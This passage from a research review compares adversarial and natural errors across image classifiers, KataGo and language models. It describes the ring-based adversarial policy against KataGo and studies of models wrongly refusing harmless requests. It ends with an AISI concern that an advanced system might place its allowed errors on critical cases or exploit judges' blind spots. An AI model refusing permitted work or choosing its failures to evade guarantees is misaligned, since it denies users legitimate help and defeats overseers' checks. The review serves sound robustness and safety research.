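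The clearest gain was on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model's accuracy was 22.7 points higher than predicted and 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart's.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that progress on natural shifts has not carried over to adversarial examples either. Accuracy on several natural shifts rises steadily with ordinary accuracy, so years of better architectures had reduced errors on those shifts. Robustness to small $\ell_\infty$ attacks doesn't follow such a trend, because ordinary training usually leaves a model with little or none of it.

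### A high correlation that is easy to misread

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison of 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. It tested them on 23 dataset shifts (eight natural shifts and 15 artificial corruptions) and six kinds of attack not used in their training.

For most shifts, robust accuracy on the original images explained over 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on shifted images. *RobustBench*, an earlier benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), found a similar trend for three shifts, using 39 models. Models that resist attacks on one set of images therefore tend to resist them on another. Because both measurements are of accuracy under attack, these results don't show a link between adversarial and natural errors.

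The relevant comparison is between a model's robust accuracy on the original images and its accuracy on shifted images without adversarial perturbations. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two for CIFAR-10 and a weak one for ImageNet. They attribute this partly to the models they trained themselves, many of which were accurate but not very robust, so the result depends partly on which models are included.

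The separation is easier to see in individual CIFAR-10 models. In the table, accuracy on shifted images is an average that weights natural shifts and corruptions equally.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, designed for corrupted images | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| PLAT, designed for corrupted images | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| BDM, adversarially trained | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
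| DDPM, adversarially trained | 88.7% | 70.6% | 66.2% |
| MART, adversarially trained | 87.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% |

DDPM and MART differ by nearly ten points in robust accuracy but by less than half a point on shifted images. CARD-Deck does best on shifted images but has almost no adversarial robustness. Its effective robustness was 5.4 points, so its higher ordinary accuracy doesn't fully explain its lead. CARD-Deck and PLAT were built for corruptions, which make up half of the shifted score, so the table is weaker evidence about natural shifts alone. Even so, whatever these two methods fixed was not the main cause of adversarial examples.

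### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

A comparison across hundreds of models mixes the effects of design, data and training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared versions of the same architecture with and without adversarial training in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they collected most of the ordinary models from elsewhere but trained many of the robust ones themselves.

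The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, first with ordinary training and then with adversarial training. ConvNeXt-B is a recent convolutional network, and ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 → 66.1 | 83.8 → 77.1 | 75.8 → 73.4 | 83.4 → 76.8 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 → 9.1 | 26.3 → 16.5 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 25.5 → 15.5 |
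| Difficult viewpoints | 12.5 → 7.5 | 19.9 → 11.5 | 13.3 → 9.4 | 20.2 → 11.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 → 2.6 | 36.6 → 12.2 | 11.4 → 8.9 | 35.8 → 13.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 → 40.3 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 46.6 → 53.5 |
| Altered textures | 7.4 → 13.2 | 21.5 → 23.6 | 10.9 → 22.2 | 17.9 → 22.7 |
| Sketches | 23.0 → 21.8 | 38.2 → 43.6 | 23.7 → 35.7 | 32.4 → 39.3 |

The row for difficult viewpoints is the most relevant to systematic failure regions. These images come from ImageNet-V, which was built by searching for camera positions from which networks fail to recognise an object. All four architectures did worse on them after adversarial training, which counts against the claim that adversarial training also repairs pose failures.

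These are raw accuracies, so part of each drop reflects the robust network's lower accuracy overall. Comparing the robust ConvNeXt-B with an ordinary ResNet-101, which has almost the same accuracy on ordinary images (77.3%), roughly corrects for this. The ResNet-101 scored 19.1% on ObjectNet and 13.6% on the difficult viewpoints, only two or three points more than the robust ConvNeXt-B. On ImageNet-R, the robust network was far ahead, at 56.8% compared with 38.7%. The two networks differ in more than adversarial training, and some of that lead must come from ConvNeXt-B's newer design, since the ordinary version scored 51.3%. Adversarial training doesn't repair viewpoint failures, but the comparison suggests that it makes them only slightly worse than the drop in ordinary accuracy would predict.

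ViT-B lost little on ObjectNet and gained most on the altered styles. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples acted as extra training data for an architecture that needs a lot of it. This is plausible, because pre-training on a larger dataset raised the ordinary ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 84.6%.

### Coarse patterns and fine detail

An image can be split into coarse patterns (low frequencies), such as the outline of a dog, and fine ones (high frequencies), such as the texture of its fur. Liu and colleagues filtered out the finest patterns from each correctly classified image and measured how much detail a network needed to keep its answer correct. For every architecture they compared, the adversarially trained network needed less detail on average than the ordinary one. The averages were 22.8 and 32.1 respectively for ResNet-50, and 21.6 and 28.1 for Swin-B.

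Networks that rely less on fine detail should do better on paintings and sketches, which lack an object's usual texture. They have no obvious advantage when an object is upside down or in a strange place, because those changes affect the coarse patterns too. Fog also changes a picture mostly at a coarse scale. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that a 10-point gain in robust accuracy on ordinary images came with a gain of only about 1 point on foggy ones.

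Reliance on fine texture is therefore a plausible shared cause of adversarial and natural errors, at least for natural errors on images whose texture is missing or misleading. Adversarial training reduces that reliance and makes both kinds of error rarer. The evidence is indirect, because adversarial training also changes many other things about the network.

### How a repair can add natural errors

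Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on a misleading feature. In a variation on the earlier two-coordinate example, the large coordinate measures the background of a photograph and the small one measures the fine markings on an animal. In ordinary photographs, both coordinates predict the class, with the same averages and spreads as before.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.2 can reverse the markings but only weaken the background, so the most robust linear classifier ignores the markings. Now suppose some photographs show each animal against the other class's usual background, so the background coordinate has the wrong sign on average in those photographs.

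| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses background and markings | 92% | 44% | 50% |
| Uses background only | 84% | 79% | 16% |

The robust classifier resists attacks much better, but it misclassifies 84% of the photographs with swapped backgrounds, compared with 50% for the less robust one. If the markings were the large coordinate and the background the small one, the most robust classifier would ignore the background and get 84% of the swapped photographs right. So whether adversarial training makes shortcuts worse depends on which is easier for an attacker to reverse, the shortcut or the feature the network should use.

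### Hard classes are also easier to attack

Within a single network, natural and adversarial errors tend to fall on the same classes. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues that compared classes in CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classified about 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly. After adversarial training, a network of the same design had a robust accuracy of about 17% on cats and 59% on ships.

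Fakorede and colleagues conclude that adversarial training unfairly hurts the harder classes. These four figures don't quite show that, because ordinary networks usually have almost no robust accuracy on any class. Adversarial training probably raised robust accuracy on both classes, but much more on ships.

Distance from the learned boundary offers a simple explanation. Suppose the distances of a group's images from the boundary follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, where a negative distance means that the image is on the wrong side. If an attacker can move an image by $\epsilon$, then

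$$\text{natural error rate}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),\qquad \text{error rate under attack}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon-m}{s}\right).$$

A smaller $m$ raises both rates. With $s=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, a group with $m=2$ has an error rate of 2% on natural images and 16% under attack. For a group with $m=1$, the rates are 16% and 50%. The same reasoning applies to groups within a class, such as faces in profile or people with a particular skin tone, if their images lie closer to the boundary.

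The model correctly predicts that ships have higher robust accuracy than cats, but it underestimates the gap. The drop from 89% to 17% for cats corresponds to a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations. The same shift would leave ships with a robust accuracy of about 33%, but the reported figure is 59%. This is only a rough check, since the accuracies come from two different networks and the distances may not be normal. The extra gap may come from adversarial training itself. Fakorede and colleagues cite earlier work finding that, as training proceeds, the network learns the adversarial versions of easy images at the expense of hard ones.

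To address this, they give more weight to an image when the network assigns a low probability to its correct class and when an attack changes the network's output a lot. They report that this made networks more robust than earlier weighting methods did, including under strong attacks.

Closeness to the boundary describes where errors occur but doesn't explain why a group lies there. Cats may be close to the boundary because they look like dogs, because the training pictures are poor, or because some labels are wrong. Closeness also doesn't explain confident failures far inside a wrong region. The correlation between classes in one network is compatible with the lack of correlation between networks. Cats can be harder to classify than ships for every network, under attack or not, even if a change that makes cats harder to attack doesn't reduce errors on cats in unusual poses.

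### More training data

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) used ordinary training on progressively larger subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and finally added images from a generative network. They measured robustness only on images that the classifier got right before the attack, so a gain in ordinary accuracy could not directly raise the robustness figure.

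As the data grew, robustness first fell while ordinary accuracy improved. With much more data, robustness rose again and came close to 100% under some attacks. Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness conflict only when data are limited.

The rise in robustness is harder to accept than the fall, because on the largest datasets the networks became so confident that the gradient of the loss almost vanished. An attack that follows this gradient, such as PGD, can then fail even if the network isn't robust. Sun and colleagues argue that the robustness was real because they had added no defence that hides gradients, but very high confidence can hide gradients by itself. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective, began to fail only on larger datasets than PGD did. In Sun and colleagues' tests of larger networks, smaller gradients also came with better resistance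 to PGD but not to Carlini–Wagner.

Later results make the optimistic reading doubtful. The network that Kindermans and Staats trained on 66 million clean curve images was still easy to attack until they added noise to the training data. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that pre-training on 14 million photographs made ViT more resistant to attack but Swin less resistant, and that all such models remained far less resistant than adversarially trained ones. The same pre-training clearly improved accuracy under natural distribution shifts. More data can therefore reduce natural errors substantially while having little consistent effect on adversarial ones.

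Sun and colleagues also found that networks became easier to attack as the number of classes grew. More classes usually mean more natural errors too, so a harder task may raise both error rates even if the errors have little else in common.

### Results from newer models

The large comparisons used models from 2023 or earlier, but newer results from Collins and colleagues (2025) and Bunzel (2026) are consistent with them. In these newer results, adversarial training gave little protection against realistic generated errors, and robust models were still less accurate on unaltered images.

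Large vision-language models seem to have reduced natural errors on rotated objects while remaining vulnerable to adversarial examples. This comparison is only suggestive because the evidence for the two findings comes from different systems and tests. Measuring effective robustness and robust accuracy on the same set of current models would provide stronger evidence.

### Why the correlation is weak

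Models such as CARD-Deck handle shifted images well but fail under almost every attack. The simplest explanation is that the two kinds of failure have separate causes. Separate causes also explain why better architectures and more data have improved natural accuracy much more than adversarial robustness. These results make it hard to argue that a single cause accounts for most of both failures.

Some natural errors may still share a cause with adversarial examples, even if side effects of adversarial training hide the connection. The gains on ImageNet-R and the losses on difficult viewpoints would be expected if adversarial training removed one source of natural errors and worsened another. But this explanation fits almost any average result, so it needs a more specific test. Researchers could train the same network several times with adversarial examples and several times without, then list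 the natural errors that reliably disappear and those that reliably appear. If adversarial examples and natural errors share a cause, the errors that disappear should mostly be ones that depended on non-robust features.

The attacks used in training may also cover the wrong changes. Small pixel changes do not include rotations, and Li and colleagues found that robustness to small pixel changes hardly predicts robustness even to some other artificial attacks. Among CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it explained almost none of the variation in robustness to attacks that slightly bend the image. A network trained against colour changes had an effective robustness of 2.8 points on shifted images, compared with −1.1 for one trained against ordinary PGD, but the networks had different architectures, which could also affect the scores. Training against a different attack does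 not always help, since a network trained against bending scored −1.6.

Training against broader attacks might well fix more natural failures, but that would be weak evidence of a common cause. An attack that can rotate an object by any angle will find natural failures such as the overturned buses, so training on its results is just training on the failure region. That could work even if pixel attacks succeed for an entirely different reason.

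## Evidence from Go programs and language models

Unlike images, Go positions and sentences cannot change by tiny amounts. Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white, and an opponent can change the board only by making legal moves. Research on Go programs and language models therefore tests whether adversarial and natural failures are linked in domains with no obvious measure of a small perturbation.

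### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

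Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. When KataGo played without search, the first version of the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Training against the corrected KataGo produced a different attack.

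The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Against the uncorrected 2022 network, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when the network searched 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a level of search that takes over an hour per move on expensive home computers. More search therefore helped the network, but it still lost most games. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it is not a strong player in general.

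It also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. These rates are low but surprising for such a weak player. In 2023 KataGo's creator, David Wu, tried test positions on both programs and on a third, MiniGo, and reported that all three badly misjudged circular groups.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, humans need a handicap to beat KataGo. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap and doubted he could do so consistently. The versions and settings of KataGo differed,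 so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the attack weakens it.

### Counting around a ring

According to Wu, KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works on almost every group but fails on large rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point exchanges information only with its neighbours. A simple way to count liberties is for each stone to pass a running total along the group in both directions.

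Suppose a group is a straight line of 20 stones with five liberties, each touching one stone. Once the totals have passed along the whole line, any stone can add the two totals it receives to its own liberties and get five. If the stones form a ring instead, the totals keep circulating. After 40 steps each total has gone around twice and counted every liberty twice, so the two add up to 20 and a group close to capture looks safe.

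Wu tested part of this idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. The error consistently disappeared when he broke the ring, even when the inner group was still surrounded and the other tactical features stayed the same. Wang and colleagues compared a circular position with one that differed by a single stone, and found that a few channels in the network's 26th layer diverged clearly. Training on circular positions changed those channels in a similar way. These results are good evidence that the ring itself matters, but they don't show that the network counts in the way Wu describes. Wu was over 70% confident in the general account.

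Wu also estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its overall win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, so training on ordinary games provides little pressure to learn a more complicated rule.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which isn't limited to passing information between neighbours. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the attack, so the weakness doesn't depend on convolution. The rarity of rings in self-play remains a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play process, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

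### What happened after retraining

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

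| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
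| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final round's | 65,536 | 42% |

For the last row, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. With a little search, the final KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary. But a separate adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defence, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training made KataGo harder to exploit.

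All the adversaries in the table used rings, though they differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. Tseng and colleagues say that people find the differences subtle and the variants no harder to defend against. But KataGo's training didn't generalise well from one kind of ring to another. Alcorn and colleagues' repair for unusual poses had a similar limit.

Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up a position where KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

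### An adversary that found a systematic failure

Positions with large rings are a convincing example of a systematic failure region, because people can describe them without looking at KataGo's errors and several programs misjudge them. The adversary's 97% win rate overstates how often KataGo would misjudge an arbitrary ring, since the adversary chooses the kinds that KataGo gets wrong. Whether the positions form a connected region depends on the space in which they are represented. People see them as variations on one theme, but the network's poor generalisation after retraining suggests that it represents the variants quite differently.

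The same weakness could also cause errors in ordinary games, where rings occasionally form. An adversarial search uncovered it. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

The Go attacks do not show that small perturbations and natural failures have a common cause, because the adversary plays a whole game of legal moves rather than slightly perturbing an input. Tseng and colleagues note that the usual definition of robustness for images has no obvious equivalent in Go. They instead ask whether an opponent can provoke blunders that a human would avoid, and how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker or to resist one during play.

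Wang and colleagues describe a closer parallel to an adversarial image, found by Lan and colleagues in 2022. Adding two chosen moves to a board made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits, although the moves barely affected which side a deeper search predicted would win. Nobody has shown that these errors have the same source as the errors on rings.

### What counts as near in text

The simplest way to measure the distance between two texts is to count the words or characters inserted, deleted or replaced, but this count is a poor guide to whether the correct answer stays the same. Adding "not" to a question can reverse its answer, while rewriting every sentence may leave the answer unchanged. Researchers therefore have to check whether the original answer is still correct after each change, however small.

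Distance could also be measured by meaning, but texts on the same subject may call for different responses. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts that mention the same event or institution, one requesting a factual explanation and the other advocacy or persuasion, and treats only the first as harmless. It also uses prompts in which an alarming word has an innocent meaning, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "liquidate assets" in venture capital.

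Researchers can also measure how close two texts are by comparing the vectors that a language model computes from them. These vectors can vary continuously, but most points between them don't correspond to any text that someone could type. An attack that changes the vectors freely may therefore find errors that no user could cause. As with image networks, the vectors for two texts can be close only because the model confuses the texts.

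These differences limit what we can infer about language from the image results. Nobody can add Gaussian noise to a sentence or move it in an arbitrary direction off the data manifold. The mathematics of concentration can apply to strings of symbols, but someone would have to show that real text is spread out enough. Superposition may apply more easily to language models, since they also store features as directions in continuous activations, but experiments on image classifiers don't establish how much it matters for language.

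### Wrongful refusals of harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the models learn a boundary between requests they accept and requests they refuse. They also end up refusing some harmless requests. The true boundary is partly a matter of policy, because people disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective* (2025) maps where prompts in several languages fall in the internal representations of several models. Harmless prompts near the boundary with the harmful region were the most likely to be refused. If this is right, many wrongful refusals are borderline errors, like the misclassified curves that barely crossed themselves.

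A second result suggests that some of these errors lie farther inside the wrong region. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmless from malicious prompts using a model's internal activations. The probe tended to classify wrongly refused prompts as malicious, and the paper concludes that the two groups overlap. But the probe learned from clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, so it may have relied on alarming words that wrongly refused prompts also contain.

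Both findings are partly circular. A model's refusal depends on its internal representation of the prompt, so we should expect refused prompts to have similar representations somewhere in the model. The maps help locate the errors, but they don't explain why the model represents those prompts that way.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the refusal of harmless queries to the training data. Harmful training requests also contain harmless material, such as an ordinary event or a plea for help, and training a model to refuse the whole request can teach it to associate the harmless part with refusal. The researchers extracted these harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers, and tested them on safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models were more likely to refuse harmless queries from a separate benchmark if their internal representations of those queries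 were close to those of the triggers.

This is a form of shortcut learning. The result is better evidence about the cause than the maps alone, because the triggers come from the training requests and not from the refusals the researchers wanted to explain. But the comparison still relies on the model's own representations, so removing particular triggers from the training data and checking which refusals disappear would be a stronger test.

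The repair in *Safety for Whom?* is consistent with a misplaced boundary. Adding the paired prompts to the training data sharply reduced refusals of harmless political prompts from outside the training distribution, while refusals of prompts the model was meant to refuse stayed high. Making the model more willing to answer in general would usually have reduced both kinds of refusal.

Attacks on safety training exploit the opposite error, in which a model accepts a request it should refuse. Wrongful refusals don't show that these attacks succeed near the same boundary, because a model could refuse too often on one topic and too rarely on another for unrelated reasons.

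### Irrelevant text and wrong answers

Adding an irrelevant passage to a question makes it much longer but doesn't change the correct answer. Unlike a typical adversarial perturbation, the same kind of passage can mislead many models on many questions without being tailored to a particular network.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between one and 15 irrelevant items to mathematical word problems and tested six models. All six became less accurate as the number of items rose. On problems that needed five reasoning steps, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one item to 19% with 15. The decline was steeper on problems that needed more steps.

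The type of distraction also matters. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on math problems in Bangla and found that the most damaging additions gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question. Models made errors on 46–94% of problems with these additions. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, had the largest overall drop, from 53.7% to 13.0% on one test. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on another, but it started at 26.4% and so could not fall as far. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, also did significantly worse as irrelevant details accumulated.

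In *DAGGER*, models that reason at length before answering still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points when given irrelevant information. This was less than the worst ordinary models lost, but the reasoning models produced about five times as much text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found no clear protection from reasoning when it added a misleading passage to tasks from a graduate economics exam. Across 60 tasks and 38 models, those that reasoned by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. Their estimated advantage over models with no reasoning mode was 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.0, which is compatible with no benefit but also with one of 8 points.

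Longer reasoning can make the problem worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes models that considered a simpler conclusion while reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant details and gave the wrong answer.

Questions with distracting passages are a candidate failure region that anyone can define without looking at a model's errors. They lie between adversarial and natural inputs, because researchers wrote the passages to cause mistakes but real questions often contain irrelevant facts too. The experiments show that errors become more common across this group, but not that the questions form a connected region inside a model, or that a model distracted by an irrelevant quantity is also easier to fool with a small, carefully chosen edit.

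### Rare errors that occur together

Concentrated failures are a problem for any safety argument that relies on a low average error rate. Suppose a system is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, and that all its errors concern one recognisable topic $T$, which also makes up 0.1% of inputs. Then

$$\Pr[\text{error}]=0.001\times1+0.999\times0=0.001.$$

The system gets every question about topic $T$ wrong and every other question right. A person who asks only about $T$ gets only wrong answers. If $T$ later grows to 5% of inputs, the overall error rate rises to 5% even though the system hasn't changed.

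A random test of 10,000 inputs cannot distinguish this system from one whose errors are scattered, because each would make about ten errors. Ten questions about the topic would distinguish them, because the system with scattered errors would answer all ten correctly about 99% of the time, while this system would answer none correctly. However, it is hard to know which topic to ask about. In KataGo's case, it took an adversary to discover that the program failed on large rings.

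Some safeguards also fail when errors are concentrated. If a system errs independently on 0.1% of attempts, a majority vote among three attempts is wrong only about three times in a million. If it instead always fails on $T$, all three attempts fail together and the vote is still wrong on 0.1% of inputs.

In its 2025 alignment research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised a more serious version of this problem. The institute hopes to prove that, with enough resources, a training process will produce a system that is honest in all but a small share $\epsilon$ of cases. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed over the data, but the institute points out that a sufficiently advanced system might control when they occur.

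Suppose such a system gives a million answers, 100 of which could cause a disaster if wrong, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1%. The guarantee allows 1,000 errors. If they fall at random, the expected number among the 100 critical answers is 0.1. A system that chose its errors could get all 100 wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

The Go results show that a system with excellent average performance can still have a failure that an opponent who knows the trigger can cause almost at will, without the system's cooperation. They do not show a system choosing its failures, because the opponent chose when KataGo made the errors that lost it the game.

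UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, therefore asks whether anything can restrict what a system is able to do in the remaining $\epsilon$ of cases, and whether theory can limit the harm its mistakes could cause. It raises the same concern about the people who judge AI systems during training, who may be reliably wrong about particular topics. A system that learned what those topics are could steer its questions towards them. One proposed problem is to design a training procedure that prevents this even when nobody knows which topics the judges get wrong.
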